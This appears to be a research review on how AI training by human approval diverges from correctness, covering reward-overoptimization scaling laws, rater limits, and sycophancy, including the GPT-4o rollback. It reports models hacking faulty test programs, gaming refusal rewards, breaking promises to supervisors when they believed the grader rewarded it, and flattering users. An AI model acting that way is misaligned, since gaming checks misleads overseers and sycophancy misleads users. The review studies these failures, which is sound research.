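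A doctor can catch an error without raising the score, for example by correcting a dangerous mistake but also deleting a minor detail that earned points. OpenAI cautions that doctors do not normally write chat-style answers, so the format may favour the models. GPT-4.1 was also both the grader and one of the models compared.

A smaller study suggests that a score like this could miss much of what doctors contribute. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some of a model's drafts directly, and told the model how to revise others. Many of their edits adapted a generic answer to local practice or to patients' expectations, which a general list of criteria might not capture. The drafts were mostly accurate, but the researchers also saw automation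 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Instructing the model took doctors less effort than editing directly but introduced errors. The study did not compare older and newer models.

OpenAI's next test did not include editing. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional when used in a workspace built for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Without the workspace, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the doctors. OpenAI built the test and chose the conditions. The scores suggest that some models now write better answers than the doctors who might be asked to rate them, but they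 don't measure how many of the models' errors those doctors would catch.

*Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education* reports how physicians and physicists rated answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o about radiology procedures. Both groups preferred the newer models. The share of answers to specific medical questions rated very good or excellent ranged from 17% to 53%, generally rising with each version. But physicians gave the newer models less credit on complex procedures, while physicists did not. Physicians may have noticed medical problems that physicists could not see, or they may have been stricter about their own subject. Only an independent check of the answers could separate these explanations, but the result is consistent with approval rising more easily among raters with less relevant knowledge.

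### How many errors experts could catch

Experts look less capable in studies with answer keys, though these studies mostly cover a single period. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) includes a set of medical answers with known flaws, and almost all the models it tested were better than an individual human expert at identifying the flaws. Several clinicians had established the correct verdicts together, so the comparison is better evidence about one expert working alone than about what the medical profession as a whole can check.

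*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured how often people were right where the AI was wrong. On 1,886 questions about knowledge, factuality, long documents and deception, the AI was right 68.9% of the time. People were right where it was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, or about 29% of the AI's errors. This share limits how many errors people could correct from their own knowledge, and the limit tightens as AI improves because the share can't exceed the AI's error rate. It doesn't estimate how many errors people would reject, since they may notice a bad argument without knowing the right answer.

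Help from the AI did not remove this limit. When the AI was unsure and showed its two best answers, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7% on those questions. The improvement came mainly from people accepting correct suggestions. They seldom corrected the AI when it was wrong.

### Errors that look better

Newer models' errors may be harder to catch. Human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which a model can supply even when the answer is wrong. Some of newer models' errors are also matters of degree. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a study in which newer chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overstated the conclusions of scientific articles more than older ones did. The researchers suggest that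 raters' preference for helpful, widely applicable answers may be one cause. They did not test whether readers noticed the exaggeration, but noticing it would require comparing the summary with the article, and people often ask for a summary to avoid that work.

People may also check less as models improve. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that users might stop checking facts altogether once AI is right often enough. This is plausible for ordinary users, and it fits the finding that assistants with a helpful record are more persuasive. Paid raters are different because their employer can mix known errors into the answers they check and reward them for staying alert.

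The clearest evidence that stronger models make less detectable errors comes from using models as raters. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that checked answers with 15 that wrote them. To reduce the effect of question difficulty, it measured error detection only on problems that every answering model had got wrong at least once. Nearly all the checkers missed more errors when a stronger model had written the answer. After an early mistake, strong models tended to keep the rest of the solution consistent with it.

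No published study appears to have had the same human experts check successive models on the same questions. Such a study would be expensive. Researchers would need about 385 wrong answers from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. A model that is right 90% of the time would have to answer about 3,850 questions to produce that many, and each question would need a trusted answer to check against.

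## Laws of reward overoptimization and what they predict

Measuring the gap between approval and correctness at many points in training would take far more human judgments than anyone has collected. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the human rater, so they could plot whole curves instead of comparing two points. Simple formulas fit these curves well, but the curves show how a small reward model's scores diverge from a large one's, so they apply to human raters only by analogy.

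### A reward model in place of people

The policies and reward models all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and the prompts were instructions like those OpenAI had used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the human's place, and its score is the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

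They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. They used either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards along the way. Both rewards start at zero for the original policy, and the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization.

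### The two formulas

Both formulas use the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one:

d = √KL

The square root is convenient because, for small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves like an ordinary distance. If R is the gain in gold reward, then for best-of-n sampling

R = d(a − b d)

and for reinforcement learning

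R = d(a − b log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. In the best-of-n formula, a is the gold reward that the policy earns per unit of distance at the start, and b measures how quickly that return shrinks as the policy moves away. The coefficients play similar roles in reinforcement learning but take different values. They also depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b under both methods, so optimization against them went wrong more slowly. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted proxies of every size.

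The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, R = ad − bd², so the slope is a − 2bd and the peak lies at

d = a / (2b)

Substituting d = a/(2b) back into the formula gives a maximum score of a²/(4b). A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

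That exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak much harder to forecast. If a researcher estimates a/b as 3 but the true value is 3.3, the KL divergence at the peak will be 21% higher than predicted for best-of-n and 82% higher for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix this, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse. A power of d also worked but required an extra coefficient.

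### A worked example

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2.5. To show the gap as well, we assume that the proxy reward rises linearly at 1.25 per unit of d.

| n | KL | d | Gold reward | Proxy reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.48 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 2.38 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 3.04 | 1.79 |
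| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.12 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 3.95 | 2.79 |

A researcher who stopped at n = 1,000 would have seen the gold reward rise and flatten but not fall. The formula, fitted to those points, would still predict a peak slightly beyond n = 1,000 and then a decline. Gao and colleagues ran a real test of such extrapolation when they forecast from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000. They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of each run and extended it to the rest, but this check is weaker because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

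The successful prediction extended to sixty times as many samples, but that increases d by only 30%. With these invented coefficients, the gold reward would not return to zero until d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n sampling, but the formula has been tested less stringently there.

The table also shows the gap widening from the start, long before the gold reward peaks. A developer who sees only the proxy reward can't tell when the gold reward peaks, because the proxy reward keeps rising. Forecasting the gap also requires forecasting the proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for that. The proxy reward was roughly linear in d, but a straight line fitted it poorly.

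More preference data helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. Penalising drift from the original policy worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the original but did not increase gold reward at a given KL divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

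### Kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification, which divides Goodhart's law into four effects.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent random error Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with a proxy reward of x, the average gold reward is

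x × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the proxy's error has the same variance as the gold reward, half of any apparent gain is real. Selecting more strongly for proxy reward still raises the gold reward, but by less than the proxy reward, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline in gold reward. Gao and colleagues link the noise to the coefficient *a* and measure its effect by how far *a* falls short of the proxy reward's slope.

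Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think this effect is mostly responsible for b, and therefore for the eventual decline.

In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. The invented statistics that misled raters in the study by Wen and colleagues are similar, because correct answers usually come with evidence but adding evidence doesn't make an answer correct. This effect would look much like regressional Goodhart in the curves.

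In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues do not expect their results to include this effect, because their models were not capable enough. They think later models may well be capable enough, that the change could be abrupt, and that the formulas may then fail. They therefore advise caution in extrapolating from the formulas.

Matching effects to coefficients is a matter of interpretation, not measurement. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues agreed that only some of the regressional effect can be cleanly separated and the rest is "a bit blurry".

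### Two policy sizes

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy did not exploit a proxy's weaknesses sooner than a smaller one. They trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

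Their tentative explanation treats reinforcement learning as a kind of Bayesian updating. The prior is the original policy's set of probabilities for the answers it might give, and training shifts probability towards the answers with higher rewards. A larger policy has a better prior because it imitates human-written examples more accurately, but the reward shifts its probabilities in the same way as a smaller policy's.

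If this held at any scale, the gap would depend on the reward model and on how hard developers optimized against it, and making the policy more capable would not widen it. The policies in the main comparison were already 100 and 500 times the size of their proxy, so a large difference in size is not enough to make the gap grow.

Still, the comparison covered only two policy sizes, and the larger policy was only the same size as the gold reward model. Neither policy was like a superhuman model, whose answers would be too advanced for both the proxy and the gold model to judge reliably. The result also describes policies that find a proxy's flaws through trial and error, while the warning about manipulation concerns policies that do more than that. Later evidence on policy size is mixed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that the effect of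 policy size depended on how they had trained the reward model to reach its verdicts.

### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

Wen and colleagues distinguished a proxy reward, a human's verdict and the truth. The gold reward stands in for the human's verdict, so the formulas describe how far a proxy diverges from the rater it imitates. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to the truth, and Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation.

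A riddle in the paper's appendix illustrates the problem: what is full of holes but still holds water? With n = 10, the policy's selected answer was a sponge, which is correct and received a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 30,000, the selected answer was a pothole, with a stiff explanation about structural vulnerability, and it received 0.55. The gold reward model scored the wrong answer higher, so by the experiment's measure the policy's answer improved. This is only one question, and scores for single questions are noisy. But averaging over many questions would not reveal such errors either, because the scores being averaged contain them.

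Wen and colleagues' result would go undetected in the same way. If human approval is the gold reward, a run in which approval rises while correctness stays flat counts as a successful run whose gold reward has not yet peaked.

The proxies' errors have a different source from a human rater's. This weakens the more hopeful reading, in which the large reward model stands for the truth, the small one stands for the human rater, and the curves show how a weak rater's approval diverges from correctness. The proxies learned from 90,000 labels that were correct by definition, so larger proxies and more labels brought them closer to the standard. Nobody has such labels for a superhuman model. A rater who mistakes confident writing for correct writing will do so in every batch, and a better reward model would reproduce that error more accurately.

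### Fresh feedback in rounds

Developers often pause training to collect new feedback on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies for this. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each starting where the last one ended, with the same a and b every time. Each round covers d/k and earns (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), so k rounds earn

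R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The rounds add b × d × log k to the gold reward. They reduce the losses from b but not the regressional shortfall in a.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best approach pooled the labels from every round and restarted the policy from its original state each time. Policies that continued from the previous round, as the formula assumes, often failed to recover once they had overoptimized. This doesn't refute the formula, because each round was a full training run rather than a small step, but it shows that practice can easily depart from the formula's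 assumptions.

New rounds of labeling help because the rater sees the policy's latest answers and marks down those with flaws the rater can see. If the answers are wrong in ways that the rater misses, the rater will still approve them.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is still subject to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

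Rafailov et al. (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of penalty for drifting from the original policy. They measured quality by the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one, instead of by a gold reward. This share rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under looser penalties, the models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

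The cause seems to be that the comparisons constrain the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. DPO's training objective only requires A and B to be equally likely, so a policy that gives each half the time satisfies it, and so does one that always answers C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can move probability onto answers that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues observed this with all three methods in a small artificial example.

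The reinforcement learning formula fitted Rafailov and colleagues' results well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. Two curves that agree within the data can place the decline at very different points when extrapolated. Rafailov and colleagues also fitted their curves to existing results and did not predict new ones. Their work therefore shows that the rise and fall also occurs in another kind of training, but not that anyone can forecast it there.

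This time, the smallest model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest was less prone to it and hardly did so at all with IPO. This need not contradict the two-size comparison. In DPO the policy also serves as its own reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other, and larger reward models had a smaller b in the original study as well. The smaller models also relied more on answer length, a crude cue vulnerable to extremal Goodhart. A superhuman policy trained by DPO would have a very capable implicit reward model, but that model would still have learned from its raters' preferences.

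### How far more comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not describe the trend as neatly as the one for reward model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing part. They conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence.

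The derivation uses a simple model in which every possible answer has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the answers are relevant to any given prompt. The policy receives M comparisons and then chooses a relevant answer. Its average gain over a policy that has no information about quality has two upper limits.

The KL limit keeps a policy close to its starting point, which restricts how much probability it can shift towards rare, excellent answers. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL limit of K can gain at most σ√(2K). Since d = √K at the limit, this maximum is about 1.41σd, which is linear in d. This explains why it is natural to measure gold reward per unit of distance, as a does.

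The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons include at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer in the comparisons. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. With a small adjustment for the case where no relevant answer appears, the limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

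The smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues also describe a way of choosing comparisons that comes within a factor of about √2 of that limit when both M and K are large. The practical advice is to let the KL limit, K, grow in proportion to log M. A tighter KL limit wastes information, and a looser one lets the policy exploit errors in the proxy with no prospect of further gain.

Under this law, the gain grows very slowly with data. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so going from 300,000 comparisons to twice the gain would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

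To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and the difference from √(log M) was not statistically significant for that proxy. Results for the larger proxies did support √(log M) over log M. The evidence is good that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker for the exact curve, which matters when extrapolating to much larger datasets.

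The law also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse. This is more reassuring about careless raters than about raters who are less capable than the model they judge. In both the theory and the experiment, raters err at random and mostly on pairs of similar quality, so more comparisons average the errors out. If raters consistently preferred persuasive wrong answers, more comparisons would reinforce the error.

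The law can help forecast how much quality at the peak will improve with more preference data, but it does not describe how far quality falls after the peak. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels and with trained policies to future work.

### Forecasting gains that people rate

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, replace the gold reward model with actual human ratings, at the price of a much shorter forecast. Their method starts with a fixed pool of answers and gradually shifts weight towards those with high proxy rewards. For small shifts, they prove that the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

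A√KL + B × KL

With d = √KL, this becomes Ad + Bd², the best-of-n formula with a = A and b = −B. Gao and colleagues found that form by trial and error, and here it follows from the mathematics of small changes.

The proof also shows what determines the coefficients. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy reward and human rating, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. A perfect proxy has a correlation of 1, so A reaches the 1.41σ in Aouad and colleagues' limit. B depends mainly on whether answers with extreme proxy rewards are better or worse than average. Two proxies can have the same correlation with human ratings but different values of B, so optimization may start giving disappointing results sooner with one than with the other.

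Researchers can estimate both coefficients from ratings collected before any optimization. Choi and colleagues took existing sets of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, estimated A and B from 30% of the items, and forecast the gain on the other 70%. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the other raters' as the standard; in one test, GPT-4o was the proxy. At a KL divergence of 0.10, the average error was between 4% and 17% of the actual gain. Including B reduced the error across the tested range by 6% to 34%.

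A KL divergence of 0.10 is very little optimization, less than picking the better of two answers produces. Choi and colleagues make no forecast outside the range they checked, and they say that a negative B means the gain is starting to flatten, not that it will eventually fall. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and, because they had no human ratings for it, measured the gain with a second reward model. The gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL divergence. Their forecasts are of human ratings, and therefore of approval. Forecasting correctness with the same method would require trusted answers in place of the ratings.

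Measuring a and b at low KL divergence takes few resources, but is unlikely to show where the peak lies. In the invented example, where a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain at a KL divergence of 0.10 is 0.296. If b were 0.1, the gain would be 0.306. This difference of about 3% is smaller than the forecasting errors that Choi and colleagues report, yet halving b moves the peak from a KL divergence of 6.25 to 25.

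## Do larger models exploit flawed rewards more?

Larger models exploit flawed rewards more in some experiments and less in others. On programming problems with a faulty test program, the share of answers that cheated was 8% for the smallest model and 65% for the largest. On questions about images, that share fell by more than half as models grew. The two policies that Gao and colleagues compared, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, behaved almost identically. Longer training has a more consistent effect than larger size, usually making exploitation worse. Much of the disagreement about size seems to come from how often a model can earn the reward without exploiting the flaw and how likely it is to find the flaw by chance, both of which change with ability.

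### Abrupt shifts in simulated agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) is an early systematic comparison. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on proxy rewards that differed from the true ones in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They made agents more capable through larger networks, longer training, finer control or more accurate observations. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

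In one traffic simulation, a neural network drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward depended on average commute time, and the proxy on average speed. Smaller networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car before the highway. This raised the average speed because other cars didn't have to brake for it, but it left the car stuck. Pan and colleagues called such changes phase transitions because behaviour shifted abruptly once the agent passed some level of capability.

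These agents were small networks that learned a single task from scratch, so the sizes at which their behavior changed don't carry over to language models. But if exploitation can begin abruptly, a flat trend among weaker models is still poor evidence about stronger ones.

### Programming problems with a faulty test program

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. They trained open models on programming contest problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The test program was incomplete and had three loopholes that let an answer pass without solving the problem. A complete test program supplied the gold reward. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete test program and under 10% on the complete one.

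By the end of training, 8% of the answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters were hacks, compared with 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues call this pattern "threshold-like", but three sizes are weak evidence for a threshold. They list a 32-billion-parameter model in their setup but give no result for it in the size comparison.

The increase from 7 to 14 billion parameters may also be partly an artefact. The 7-billion-parameter model's other scores match those of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, while the 14-billion-parameter model had already learned to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model hacked more than 48% of the time, so comparing two instruction-tuned models would probably show a smaller increase. The large difference between 1.5 and 7 billion is harder to explain as an artefact.

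Training length mattered at least as much as size. In the 14-billion-parameter run, the pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the faulty tests climbed to 86%. The hacking rate did not stay above 25% until about step 164. A researcher who stopped at step 100 would have seen a model still improving at programming.

### Image questions with a reward for refusing

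Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in models that answer questions about images. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Their crudest reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added points for mentioning visual details, again by matching keywords. A much larger model from the same family, with 235 billion parameters, then judged which responses were reward hacking.

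| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Form and reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Form, reference answer and visual details | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Hacking fell with size under all three rewards, but it hardly changed between 8 and 32 billion parameters under the crudest one. Improving the reward reduced hacking about as much as using a much larger model. The 4-billion-parameter model hacked less under the second reward than the 32-billion-parameter model did under the first. The third reward was slightly worse than the second at every size, because models could earn its extra points by naming objects without using the image properly.

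Other measures from the same experiment are less favorable to larger models. Under the crudest reward, the judge scored 54.9% of the largest model's responses lower than those it gave before reinforcement learning, although only 18.3% counted as hacking. Under the second reward, the share scored lower did not fall steadily as size increased, going from 40.0% to 35.3%, 41.7% and then 26.4%. Larger models may have had more room to get worse because their original answers were better.

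The trend also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. With the DAPO algorithm, hacking fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With RLOO, it stayed between 67% and 68% at every size tested, and the average damage to response quality grew with size. All the algorithms optimised the same reward, so a size trend measured with one may not hold for another.

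Stronger models also did better on *SpecBench*, a test of coding agents on long projects. It measures the gap between an agent's score on tests it can see and its score on hidden ones. According to *SpecBench* (2026), agents with higher general ability had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some. Both weak and strong agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. However, a weak agent can have a large gap without exploiting anything, if its code works in the tested cases but fails in others. The comparison is also between finished models, which differ in much more than size. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer any general effect of scale from differences in hacking rates between models.

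### More training instead of more parameters

Comparing versions of one model avoids some of these problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, which share a base model, on the same tool-use tasks. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to reason, exploited flaws in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for V3. The models have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. But their training differed in several ways, and R1-Zero's longer reasoning might help it find exploits.

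In a more detailed comparison, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what it believed its grader would reward, even when its users or developers wanted something else. Ordinary tests can't show this, because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader and developers agree.

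The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by fine-tuning two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but they could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

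At the early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues also planted beliefs about three harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. On two of the four main evaluations, though, the increase was small or inconsistent.

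This experiment measures a model's disposition to follow its grader, not its exploitation of a real flaw, because the researchers supplied the beliefs. That disposition matters for human raters because a model that follows its grader will also follow the grader's mistakes once it can predict them. More training could then widen the gap between approval and correctness even if the raters and their instructions stayed the same.

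The result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in their training tasks and probably in how much reinforcement learning they received, so both findings could be right.

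Several recent papers borrow from evolutionary biology to try to explain why such traits spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues describe mathematically which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, over tricks that fool only one particular test program. A toy model in the forum post *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis.

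Training can make a trait more common even when the trait does not affect reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Another trait became more common when it was positively correlated with that quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. If none of the policy's actions showed the trait at the start, training could not change how common it was.

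### Sycophancy and model size

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. It exploits a flaw in approval, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. The classic evidence on model size comes from Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave Anthropic models a short user biography that hinted at the user's views, then asked a question on which people disagree. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would favour. Models with 52 billion parameters did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about language-processing research.

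Surprisingly, models that had received no RLHF were about as sycophantic as those that had received a lot. Perez and colleagues suggest that models learn sycophancy from internet discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views. The reward model they examined gave sycophantic answers higher scores, so RLHF may have helped to preserve the behavior.

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found a similar trend in Google's PaLM models. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased sycophancy by 19.8%, and going from 62 to 540 billion increased it by a further 10.0%. Each step made the model roughly eight times larger, so sycophancy grew more slowly in the second. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions also increased sycophancy, although it did not involve human preferences.

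Opinion questions have no correct answer, so agreeing with the user on them is not necessarily an error. Wei and colleagues also tested models on sums that were obviously false. The larger instruction-tuned models rejected these sums when asked directly but often accepted them when the user claimed to agree with them, so an inability to recognize false sums does not explain the errors. A little extra fine-tuning on examples where a statement's truth did not depend on the user's opinion considerably reduced the problem.

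In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether raters reward this behaviour. They analysed existing human comparisons of answers and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They then wrote responses to people who held common misconceptions. The reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a sycophantic response above a plain correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time when the correction also explained the mistake helpfully. People usually preferred the helpful correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

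A rater who shares the user's misconception has no reason to mark down an answer that repeats it. The difference between the plain and the helpful corrections shows that better explanations help, but they help least when the rater knows little about the question.

More recent measurements suggest that models are still sycophantic and that people still prefer sycophantic responses. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models on personal dilemmas. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic responses left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants still rated those responses higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

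But larger and newer models are not always more sycophantic. On a sycophancy test in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early data from real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI had begun measuring sycophancy and training against it, which probably explains the drop better than any difference in size. OpenAI could do this because people can recognise flattery once they know to look for it.

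### The GPT-4o rollback

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, gave OpenAI a strong reason to start measuring sycophancy. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

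The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably increased sycophancy further because they can favour agreeable answers. It also suspected that the model's memory of earlier conversations contributed in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of each change.

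The checks before release had also mostly measured approval. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were positive. It later described this decision as wrong, and said it would in future treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good.

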